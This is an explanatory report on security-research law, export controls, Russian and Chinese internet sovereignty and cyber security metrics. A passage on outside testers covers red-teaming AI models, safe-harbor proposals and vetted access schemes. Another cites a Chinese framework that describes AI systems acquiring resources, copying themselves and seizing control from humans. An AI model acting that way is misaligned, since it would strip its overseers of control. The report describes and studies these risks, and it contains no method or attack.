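Congress passed the first federal hacking law in 1984, a year after the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A House committee's report on the bill cited the film as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into others. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 expanded that law, and it is now a crime to obtain information from almost any internet-connected computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Congress did not define "without authorization", and prosecutors don't have to show that the intruder meant any harm. Companies can also sue over losses of at least $5,000, including the cost of investigating the intrusion.

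The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 was mainly a response to the copying of films and music. Section 1201 bans bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so the ban can cover the encryption on a camera. The act has an exception for security testing, but it is so narrow that few researchers relied on it. In the best-known case, a group at Princeton withdrew an accepted paper after the music industry threatened them over their research on the industry's copy protection.

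The Supreme Court narrowed the hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) reported that, while the case was pending, more than 75 security researchers signed a letter asking the court not to read the law in a way that would criminalize their work. The court ruled six to three that people exceed their authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so misusing it didn't violate this law.

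The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate or whether a company's terms of service can too. The camera's server had no working barrier, but its owner never meant strangers to see the videos, so a court could decide that case either way.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and who use the results mainly to improve security. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

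The Librarian of Congress also grants exemptions from section 1201 for only three years at a time. The first broad exemption for security research, granted in 2015, covered consumer devices, cars and some medical equipment, and was extended to most other devices in 2018. The current version, from 2024, lets the researcher break the camera's encryption but does not allow anyone to distribute a tool for doing so.

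### Evidence that researchers hold back

Software companies used to answer complaints about these laws by pointing out that the evidence was anecdotal. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tried to measure the problem in two ways.

A research team first recruited two academics and two independent researchers to ask 75 makers of consumer products for permission to test one product each. Fifteen companies agreed, but only two set no conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published results. The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20, not counting companies that may not have received the request or exchanges that the team broke off. Two other people agreed to send requests but withdrew because they feared that companies would retaliate.

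The gap between academics and independents may partly reflect who the four individuals were, since the companies could look up their records. Silence is also weak evidence of hostility, because a busy manager might ignore a stranger's email without thinking of suing. The team also refused all requests for a phone call, which ended six conversations that might have gone well.

For the second part, a survey, the team invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists and received 110 usable responses. About half of the respondents had feared legal action over their research, and about a quarter had changed or abandoned a project because of that fear. Twenty-two per cent had received legal threats, though only two people had been defendants in court. One respondent had kept a vulnerability secret for a decade.

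Only 8 per cent of those invited took part, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, the mailing lists would miss anyone the law had deterred from security research altogether. The survey shows that some active researchers held back, but not what share of all researchers did or how many flaws went undiscovered as a result.

A newer survey suggests that legal threats often fail to suppress finished work. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, all volunteers. About half had received a legal threat, and 63 per cent of those did not retract or change their work. However, 44 per cent of all respondents said that fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected what they did. The rate of legal threats was higher than in 2017, but this doesn't show that they have become more common,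 because the two surveys used different recruitment methods.

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 British and American researchers about 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They chose people who had faced legal risks, so the study can't show how common such trouble is, but it does show how researchers respond. Some keep the flaws they find secret because they are afraid to report them. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes one researcher who was offered a large sum for a collection of such flaws and for silence, but refused after some hesitation. A law against hacking had in effect led this researcher to keep a stockpile of flaws like those that intelligence agencies build deliberately.

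The researchers in that study mentioned contract law more often than any hacking statute. A company's terms of service may forbid testing its product or publishing the results, and neither *Van Buren* nor the 2022 policy stops the company from suing a researcher who breaks those terms. Some also worried about fraud laws, because studying how a website treats different people can mean opening accounts under false names. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) finds that researchers have had little guidance on this. Many threats are bluffs, and one lawyer told Park and Thomas that merely turning up often made a company back down, but that helps only researchers who can get a lawyer.

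### British reform in late 2026

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and has no defence for research in the public interest. According to Computer Weekly, the Act was partly a response to a journalist's intrusion into BT's systems. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who met "certain safeguards".

The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May 2026 that those safeguards would exclude nearly everyone. The defence would cover only scanning systems that face the internet, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they saw a flaw. Under that rule, the researcher with the camera could not have looked up the friend's kitchen, and companies often ignore reports without proof. Only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation would qualify,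 and about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry hold it. They would also have to do the tests themselves, and officials had not said whether a test by an AI agent would count.

The government fears that a broad defence would give criminals an excuse. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have looser laws and have reported no trouble convicting hackers. Germany is a doubtful example, because in 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a company's database with a password found in its software, even though the programmer had reported that some 700,000 customers were exposed. The German Informatics Society was still campaigning for a change to the law in August 2026 (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, 2026). *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* lists Belgium, Malta, the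 Netherlands and Portugal as EU countries that legally protect good-faith security research.

British legislators have tried several times to add a defence to other bills. In February 2026 they debated two proposals for a review of the act and withdrew them after ministers offered assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. In May the government said it would put the reform in a National Security Bill. A supporter of the reform told Computer Weekly that defenders needed it because attackers were already using AI to find and exploit zero-days. Members of the House of Lords were still calling for the change that summer. By late November the government had still not published its wider cyber security plan, which was first due in 2025 (Martin, 2026, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*).

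### Export controls on "intrusion software"

Export controls on hacking tools began as an attempt to protect dissidents. In 2011 Egyptian protesters who entered a state security building found an offer to sell the government FinFisher, a British-German spyware product. A year later the Citizen Lab found FinFisher in emails sent to Bahraini activists. Campaigners wanted governments to be able to block such sales, and Britain took a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement. This is a group of about forty countries that agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control. Each member then writes the agreed list into its own law.

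In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the list. They defined it as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that the program ran instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems and software that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. For a spyware company, that meant the program an operator uses to infect phones and read the data they send back. The members did not control intrusion software itself, so the controls did not cover people who crossed a border with an infected phone.

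Almost any serious exploit, such as the overlong name typed into a bank's login page, alters a program's normal course to run outside instructions. The wording therefore also covered the tools companies use to test their own defences, which generate and deliver such exploits. "Technology" includes know-how, so it could also cover a researcher's explanation of how to exploit a flaw. The controls exempted published information, but responsible researchers report flaws privately to the manufacturer first. Someone who posted a flaw on the internet, where criminals could read it, would therefore have faced less legal risk than someone who emailed it privately to a foreign company.

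The European Union applied the controls from the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a stricter version that would have required a licence to export to any country except Canada. The department also said it would normally refuse licences for products that included or supported zero-day exploits. Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical, and several human rights groups that had campaigned against spyware asked for narrower wording.

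The department dropped the draft, and the United States renegotiated the controls with the other members. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology exchanged to report and fix vulnerabilities or to respond to attacks. They also narrowed the software controls to focus on command and control, the systems that direct intrusion software once it is installed. The American rule, which took effect in March 2022, lets companies export most of these items without a licence. The main restrictions apply to embargoed countries, to government customers in countries such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and to sellers who know the buyer plans to break into someone's computer.

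Most of the harm that critics described never happened, because the American draft never became law. There is some evidence of deterrence elsewhere. In 2015 HP withdrew its support from a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how Japan applied the controls. The controls did less harm in Europe than the objections to the American draft might suggest, perhaps because European governments gave broader licences.

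The controls had a mixed record against spyware. In 2016 Italy cancelled the general licence of the spyware company Hacking Team, which then needed approval for each sale outside Europe. But Israel's defence ministry licensed the Israeli company NSO to export its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. Licensing does little to stop a sale that the licensing government wants to go ahead.

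### China's duty to report flaws

China's rules, in force since September 2021, require companies that provide network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the company has a fix, and they may not give an unpublished flaw to any foreign organization except the product's maker. According to the Atlantic Council, by the end of that year the legal environment seemed likely to discourage Chinese security research.

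In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud company found a very dangerous flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a huge number of servers, and told the volunteers who maintain it, as most security specialists would recommend. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the government promptly.

American law can make researchers afraid of the company they report a flaw to, while the Chinese rules inform the state of the flaw before most customers can get a patch. The official purpose is to get flaws fixed, and the ministry can use early notice to warn the operators of important systems. But an intelligence agency with access to the reports could use them for attacks. In 2022 Microsoft said the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days, though it inferred this mainly from the timing.

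### Outside testers of AI models

Outside testers of AI models face many of the same problems. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a tester has to ask it, and the company's terms of service usually forbid the request. The company can then cut off the tester's access by closing the account, whereas it can't take back a camera that a researcher has bought. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a DMCA exemption for research on harmful AI behaviour, partly because the main obstacle was the companies' control of their platforms rather than section 1201.

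Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith research. Companies might give access only to testers they expect to be friendly, so the paper suggested letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers. The promises would apply only to people who followed rules on avoiding harm and reporting what they found, so a malicious user posing as a researcher would not be protected if they broke those rules. More than 350 people signed a letter in support.

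*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre and colleagues, dealt with how testers report the flaws they find. Many companies' programmes for reporting ordinary security bugs excluded flaws in how a model behaves. The paper proposed a standard report form and a central body to pass reports to the companies affected, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others. Governments test some models before release by agreement with the companies, but this does little for testers who have no such agreement.

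In 2026 AI companies began vetting people who wanted to use models for security work. A request to find an exploitable flaw in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker, so a filter that blocks attackers also blocks defenders. In February OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, under which its models refused fewer requests from users who verified their identity. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about a dozen large partners and about 40 other organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release.

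Such schemes let defenders look for flaws before attackers have the same tools. They also tend to favour established organizations, though individuals could apply to OpenAI's. Companies in the 2017 study showed a similar preference when they answered professors and ignored independent researchers. The schemes cover using a model to examine other software, so someone who wants to show that the model itself is unsafe still needs the protection that Longpre and colleagues asked for.

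## Information security and cyber sovereignty in Russia and China

American and British legislators wrote their hacking laws to stop people from getting into computers without permission. Russian and Chinese laws on "information security" also cover people who publish or read material the government considers dangerous.

Western officials mostly use "cyber security" to mean keeping intruders out of systems and keeping the systems running. In Russian thinking, a hostile article on a website that works perfectly can also be a cyber security problem. Kamusella (2026), in *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation*, explains that network defence is one part of a field that also includes the media, public opinion, protest and historical memory. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the referent object, or the thing to be protected, includes the political order and the nation's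 values, so even an accurate news report can threaten it. China's government takes a similar view. Both governments defend this view with the doctrine of cyber sovereignty, which holds that each state may control the networks and information within its borders.

Western governments sometimes treat content as a security matter too. The European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and in 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, partly because it feared China could manipulate what users saw. These measures named particular companies, which challenged them in court and lost, whereas Russia and China treat everything their citizens can see as a security matter.

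### Russia's doctrines of 2000 and 2016

According to Kamusella, much of Russia's approach to information security comes from the First Chechen War of 1994 to 1996. Reporters exposed military failures and civilian deaths, and many officials concluded that the state had lost an "information war" despite its far stronger army.

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's first Information Security Doctrine in September 2000. In it, the Russian Federation (2000) listed malicious programs and intercepted data alongside threats to the country's "spiritual revival", and warned that foreign media might push Russian news agencies out of their own market. The document also had liberal elements, listing excessive restrictions on information and official acts that infringed citizens' rights as threats, and the prohibition of censorship as a national interest.

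The Russian Federation (2016) adopted its second doctrine after large protests in Moscow, the Arab Spring, the Snowden disclosures and the annexation of Crimea. The doctrine no longer lists the ban on censorship among the national interests. In it, the government accused foreign intelligence services of using human rights groups to destabilize other countries. It also objected to "biased assessments" in the foreign press and to pressure on young Russians to abandon traditional values. Pynnöniemi, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, described the doctrine's outlook as that of a besieged fortress. One of the doctrine's aims was a national system for managing the Russian part of the internet.

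### How Russia filters and cuts off the internet

In 2018 Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram by giving internet providers lists of forbidden addresses. Telegram kept moving to new addresses at big cloud companies. The censorship agency, Roskomnadzor, responded by blocking millions of these companies' addresses, which disrupted unrelated services, and it eventually gave up.

The 2019 "sovereign internet" law replaced this method. Officials presented it as a way to keep the Russian internet running if foreigners cut it off, and its sponsors cited the aggressive tone of the 2018 American cyber strategy. The law requires every provider to install filtering boxes that only Roskomnadzor controls. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) describes how the boxes inspect traffic, recognize an app by the pattern of its data rather than its address, and then slow or block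 the connection. Roskomnadzor first used the boxes in 2021 to slow Twitter, according to Peterstam (2026).

Many Russians get around the boxes with a VPN, which carries their traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere. According to the VPN provider Amnezia, as reported in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026), the system now finds these tunnels by picking out servers with a lot of traffic and looking for several weak signs at once, such as the size and order of data packets and the timing of the first exchange. If it finds enough signs, it automatically blocks the connection. The boxes can't always keep up with the volume of traffic, so blocked sites occasionally reappear. The government plans to raise their capacity two and a half times by 2030, for about $186 million.

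Since 2025, Russian authorities have also shut down mobile internet across whole regions. During a shutdown, phones can reach only a whitelist of approved services, which began in September 2025 with 57 websites, including banks, state news and the government portal. By November 2026 it had more than 900 services and was close to the most that mobile operators could handle, as the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, admitted in Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

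The shutdowns have become routine. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) cites monitoring data showing that only 30.5 per cent of mobile sessions in the region around Moscow ran without restriction in July. Amnezia, which sells a way around censorship and so has an interest in publicizing the problem, counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. However, the government announces some restrictions itself. *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the government limited mobile internet in central Moscow for three days in late October during two international summits.

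Officials are also trying to close a gap in the whitelist. A VPN server or banned site that shares a block of internet addresses with an approved service may stay reachable when the rest of the internet is off. According to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026), the digital ministry told hosting companies in August to move approved sites into separate address blocks, a plan the FSB security service had endorsed.

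These measures leave Russia partly connected to the global internet. The law also created a Russian version of the internet's directory, which turns website names into numerical addresses. In February 2026 the authorities deleted YouTube, WhatsApp and several foreign news sites from it. When Mediazona checked the 10,000 most popular names, it found that nearly all the missing ones were already blocked by other means, and users could still switch to a foreign directory. Kamusella expects Russia to keep its foreign connections and build the power to slow or cut them at will.

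### China's claim to a sovereign internet

China started filtering internet traffic earlier than Russia and had an easier task. Nearly all its foreign traffic runs through a few state-owned carriers, so it could put filters at the border before most of its people were online. Russia had to install filtering equipment on thousands of existing private networks.

The Chinese government set out the principle of cyber sovereignty in a white paper, *The Internet in China*, in June 2010. Google had stopped censoring its Chinese search results three months earlier, and the authorities had just restored internet access in Xinjiang, which they had cut off for ten months after deadly riots. The white paper promised citizens freedom of speech online. It also stated that the internet within Chinese territory was under Chinese sovereignty, and it banned content that subverted state power, damaged the state's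 honour or spread rumours.

At a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, Xi Jinping presented cyber sovereignty as a principle for all countries. Xi argued that each state had the right to choose how to develop and regulate its own internet, and to take part in international internet governance as an equal. Xi also argued that no country should seek "cyber hegemony" or interfere in another's internal affairs. This appealed to governments that resented American influence over the internet, whether or not they censored it.

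China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017. Much of it would look ordinary in Europe, including the duties to guard against intrusions and protect personal data. It also requires operators of critical infrastructure to store important data in China, makes people register under their real names, and forbids using networks to overthrow the socialist system. During a serious public disturbance, the government can restrict communications in the affected area.

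The legislature amended the law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendments formally place cyber security work under the Communist Party's leadership and add an article that promotes AI research and calls for closer supervision of AI's risks. They also raise the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. A company can face that fine if its security failings cause critical infrastructure to lose its main functions, or if its failure to remove banned content has especially serious consequences.

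### The dispute at the United Nations

In 1998, Russia submitted a draft resolution on information security to the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote as Resolution 53/70, which did little more than invite governments to send in their views. Kamusella sees the resolution as the start of a long campaign to bring information security under rules between states.

In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct. Its arms control provisions would have committed states not to use networks for hostile acts or spread "information weapons". States would also have helped one another curb information that undermined a country's political stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". Western governments feared this would let a state treat a foreign newspaper or an exiled blogger as an aggressor. The United States also had a self-interested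 reason to resist, since it had just used Stuxnet and had little wish to limit such weapons. A revised code in January 2015, with six sponsors, dropped the reference to the spiritual and cultural environment but kept a promise not to use networks to undermine other states' stability. The General Assembly adopted neither version.

Russia had more success in negotiations on cybercrime. The main treaty was the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia refused to join. It objected above all to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if someone with the legal right to disclose the data agrees. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to negotiate a new convention. Russia's draft would have created offences of extremism and incitement to subversive activities. The other negotiators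 removed these, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

Most of the offences in the treaty's final text, such as hacking, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children, are uncontroversial. Civil liberties groups and many technology companies were more worried about the rules on sharing evidence, which cover any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If insulting the president carries five years in one country, its police could ask another country for a critic's emails. The other country may refuse if the act is not a crime there or if it thinks the request is political, but this depends largely on how carefully its officials check the request. The treaty also lets each state decide whether the hacking offence requires dishonest intent, so it offers security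 researchers no firm protection.

Supporters answer that another clause forbids using the treaty to suppress human rights. Iran apparently thought that clause could have some effect, because it tried to delete it in the final negotiations, losing by 102 votes to 23. Kamusella considers the treaty a partial success for Russia because it moved the subject to the United Nations, but describes the text as a compromise rather than Russia's own.

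### Foreign threats and domestic control

Russia and China had good reason to fear depending on American technology. In 2000 and again in 2016, Russian officials complained that other countries were using their technological lead to dominate the information space, and Snowden's documents confirmed much of the fear of surveillance. Dependence also exposed ordinary people to foreign decisions, and sovereignty policy could protect them. When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, their cards kept working inside the country because Russia had built its own payment processing after the first sanctions of 2014.

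The Snowden disclosures of 2013 gave the Russian and Chinese governments a better argument for policies they already wanted, but did not prompt those policies, which were well under way. Russia's first information security doctrine and China's first border filters came more than a decade earlier.

The measures themselves are better evidence of what Russia and China fear. A government that feared only foreign spies would encourage strong encryption, buy equipment it could inspect and prepare backup connections. Russia and China have done some of this, but Russia has also throttled WhatsApp, whose end-to-end encryption keeps out the NSA and everyone else, and pushed people towards Max, a state-backed messenger. Moving to Max does little to protect Russians from foreign spies. Mediazona reports that Russian units in Ukraine received orders not to use it because it wasn't secure enough, and that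 officials were buying separate phones to keep it away from their own data.

The mobile shutdowns are harder to judge. Officials justify them by the threat of Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks to send video and receive commands. Mediazona objects that strikes continue in the south despite the shutdowns, and that the shutdowns reach cities far from the front, such as Tyumen. Neither point is decisive, because there might have been more strikes without the shutdowns, and Russian officials reported drones at Tyumen in October 2025. The rules are stronger evidence that drones are not the only reason. In February 2026 the lower house of parliament approved a bill letting the FSB order operators to cut off communications, and an amendment removed the requirement of a security threat. The FSB also told several large banks to install equipment that gives it access to communications,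 a demand unrelated to drones, and banks that did not comply lost their places on the whitelist.

Human Rights Watch (2025) similarly found that the 2019 law may not have fully achieved its stated purpose but had made censorship and mass surveillance easier. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also describes the measures of 2025 and 2026 as a censorship campaign.

Fear of American power explains the payment system, the domestic software and part of the data storage rules. Domestic control is a much better explanation for the filtering, the messenger and the bans on political content. Officials may still be sincere, because someone who believes that foreign governments organize protests will see no difference between defending the country and silencing its critics. This makes the belief very hard to correct from inside the system.

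### The same vocabulary applied to AI

Russia has begun to write sovereignty into its AI law. A statute that Putin signed on 26 July 2026 creates two official kinds of large model. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that a "sovereign" model must be one that a Russian company develops and controls throughout its life, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source parts. Both must conform to the country's traditional moral and spiritual values, and the government can require state bodies to use only these models. These rules take effect in March 2027.

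Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, report how officials plan to check AI models against values from a presidential decree. The digital ministry is drafting the procedure with the FSB and another security agency. Developers would disclose how their models filter answers, and accredited laboratories would question each model and try to get past its safeguards, using the values as a benchmark. This is a clear case of technification, because the laboratories would report a political judgement about acceptable opinions as a test score.

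Some of Russia's "sovereign" AI models draw on Chinese work. Yandex built one of its leading models from Qwen, which was developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, and engineers at the state-controlled bank Sber say they modelled their system's design on China's DeepSeek. Earlier Russian concerns about foreign dependence would have been mainly about American companies such as Microsoft.

China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a technical standard of February 2024 sets out how companies should test for this. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those used in a test. The company also needs 500 harmless questions on sensitive-sounding subjects, of which the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated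 content. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles, much as Xi Jinping had done for the internet ten years earlier.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure how far this vocabulary differs from the West's. They identified the words that appeared within 15 words of "safety" more often than chance would predict in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The most closely associated word was "health" in the European Union's texts and "robustness" in American texts. In Chinese texts, the word most closely associated with *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability". They conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name, so an agreement on "AI safety" may conceal that they have no common subject.

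The laws support the conclusion better than the word counts do. Each word falls into up to 15 overlapping stretches of text, and the published counts suggest that the Chinese result rests on about nine uses of "stability" and the American one on a single use of "robustness". "Secure and stable operation" is also a stock phrase in Chinese for a network that works properly, so some of those nine uses may not refer to public order. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a search for it picks up passages about security that a search for the English word "safety" misses. The study's finding that Chinese rules centre on generated content and its labelling is more convincing, because the labelling and chatbot rules clearly focus on these.

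Chinese officials also warn that humans could lose control of AI, a danger that has little to do with political content. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, describes a future in which AI systems acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Chinese and Western officials seem to mean the same thing by loss of control, which gives them more to negotiate about than Guo and Zhang allow. They may still find it hard to agree on remedies, since a government that can inspect a model and shut it down for safety can use the same powers to dictate its answers.

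## Whether cyber security improved

Governments justified cyber commands, stockpiles of secret software flaws and, in Russia and China, censorship partly as ways to make networks safer. By 2025 defenders were finding intruders much faster than in 2011, and the software that companies sent for testing had fewer serious flaws. But successful attacks also cost victims more, and it is hard to tell how much treating cyber security as an emergency contributed to any of these changes.

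### What would count as improvement

In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) judge progress by whether attackers find their work harder, software contains fewer exploitable flaws, and attacks do less harm. Harm matters most but is very hard to count, and they found no solid figures even for deaths. In 2019 Reid knew of no deaths from cyber attacks, but in 2025 a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result.

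Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, partly blames the lack of national measures of progress on decision-makers, who for years set no clear goal. Police statistics are not an adequate substitute, as *Advancing Accurate and Objective Cybercrime Metrics* (2020) describes a global shortage of official data on online crime.

The available figures also depend on reporting rules. By the end of 2009, 45 American states required companies to tell people when their personal data was lost or stolen. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2021) points out that many breaches enter the statistics only once a law forces companies to disclose them, so a new law makes breaches seem to rise. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says that companies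 mostly did not have to disclose ransomware or espionage, and kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

The growth of the internet complicates any comparison over time. Suppose a country has 10 million internet users and 1 million attacks in a year, or one attack for every ten users. Some years later it has 30 million users and 2 million attacks. The number of attacks has doubled, but there is now one for every fifteen users, so each user's risk has fallen by a third.

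Jardine (2015) complained in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* that security companies and journalists nearly always reported totals and ignored rates. The number of new software vulnerabilities rose from 5,562 in 2008 to 6,549 in 2014, but the number per million internet users fell from 3.56 to 2.24.

The number of vulnerabilities per user is a poor measure of security, though, because a flaw in Windows threatens everyone who runs it and is no less dangerous to each of them when more people use it. Attacks per user is a better measure, and Jardine's figures for it are less comforting. Web-based attacks recorded by the security company Kaspersky rose from about 15 per thousand users in 2008 to 490 per thousand in 2014. The rate peaked in 2012 and the total in 2013, so the only period in which attacks rose while attacks per user fell was between those two years. Kaspersky counts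 attacks that its own products detect, so the total also rises when it gains customers.

An overall rate can get worse even while the rate in every group improves. Suppose a rich country has 900 computers, of which 1 per cent have a virus, and a poor country has 100, of which 10 per cent do. Together, 19 of the 1,000 computers have a virus. Later both rates fall by a fifth, to 0.8 and 8 per cent, but each country now has 1,000 computers. Now 88 of the 2,000 computers have a virus, so the combined rate has more than doubled, from 1.9 to 4.4 per cent. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Jardine (2017), in *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong*, argues that it may explain many of the worsening trends in online security.

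Geer (2015), head of information security at In-Q-Tel, an investment fund for American intelligence agencies, agreed with Jardine that rates matter more than counts. But he objected that ordinary years are a poor guide when a few rare events cause most of the damage, as with earthquakes. An average of losses through 2016 would have missed the enormous cost of the NotPetya attack in 2017.

### Faster detection and larger losses

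Healey and Jain collected figures that security companies publish about their own customers. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which CISA sponsored, uses a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the latest detection times from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
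|---|---|---|---|
| Median time before a victim detects an intruder | over 400 days (2011) | 14 days (2025) | Healey and Jain; Kutscher |
| Tested applications with none of the most critical kinds of web flaw | 32% (2020) | 52% (2025) | Healey and Jain |
| Median time to fix serious flaws that hired testers found | 112 days (2017) | 37 days (2024) | Healey and Jain |
| Yearly chance that a typical firm has an incident | 2.5% (2008) | 9.3% (2024) | Cyentia Institute |
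| Median loss from an incident | $190,000 (2008) | almost $3 million (2024) | Cyentia Institute |

The fall in detection time is the strongest evidence that defenders have improved. Ransomware shortens the average because the attackers reveal themselves when they demand money, but Healey and Jain report that detection time has fallen even after allowing for this. Victims were also the first to notice the intrusion in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 43 per cent the year before.

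Spies are still much harder to find than other intruders. The median time to detect an intrusion was 122 days for espionage cases in 2025, compared with 11 days for all cases in 2024. Mandiant (2026) attributes a rise in detection times mainly to intruders who hide in equipment such as routers, which usually can't run monitoring software.

Some figures could be evidence either that security improved or that it didn't. In 2018 attackers took an average of 63 days to start using a newly disclosed flaw, and by 2023 they took five. Healey and Jain read this as a good sign, because attackers may have to hurry when companies install patches quickly. It could also mean that attackers had become faster. In 2025 the estimated average was minus seven days, meaning attackers typically struck a week before a patch existed, when prompt patching could not have stopped them.

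The software figures come from companies that sell testing, and their customers probably take more care than most. The loss figures are biased in the opposite direction, because expensive incidents are more likely to become public. The Cyentia Institute attributes the early rise in incidents partly to disclosure laws, which is a reason to discount some of it. The rise since 2019 is more believable because it coincides with the spread of ransomware.

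The yearly chance of an incident more than doubled for firms with revenue under $100 million, but for those above $100 billion it fell by between a third and a half, depending on which of the study's figures one uses. The biggest companies can afford specialists and round-the-clock monitoring, so this difference suggests that defence works for firms that can pay for it, though the data can't establish the cause.

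Healey and Jain cite figures from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency tracing company, showing that ransomware gangs' total revenue fell by 35 per cent in 2024. The number of victims that year was still at or near a record. Chainalysis credited the fall to police operations, international cooperation and victims' growing refusal to pay. But a hospital that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems, and Cyentia Institute found that the cost of ransomware incidents had risen sharply. Nearly all of these figures predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026.

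### What cybercrime costs

In 2012 the British Ministry of Defence wanted a study of cybercrime because people suspected that earlier studies had exaggerated the problem. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, separated old crimes that had moved online from crimes that exist only because of computers. In *Plus Ça Change*, Clayton (2019), who worked on that paper, reported that tax and welfare fraud cost hundreds of dollars per person, fraud that had moved online cost tens of dollars, and purely computer-based crime cost about ten cents. Defence against cybercrime cost about $100 per person.

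Spending more on defence than criminals steal isn't necessarily wasteful. A town may be right to keep its locks even if they cost more than burglars take. But Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) argued that governments should put much more effort into catching the criminals, most of whom operated with impunity.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) repeated the 2012 study and got much the same result. It found that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, was now online. Payment fraud had doubled, but payments had grown slightly faster. Losses reported to the FBI from scams in which criminals impersonate a supplier or a chief executive by email rose from $226 million in 2014 to about $1.3 billion in 2018. Clayton still saw no compelling evidence on how much industrial espionage cost, although governments kept stressing the threat.

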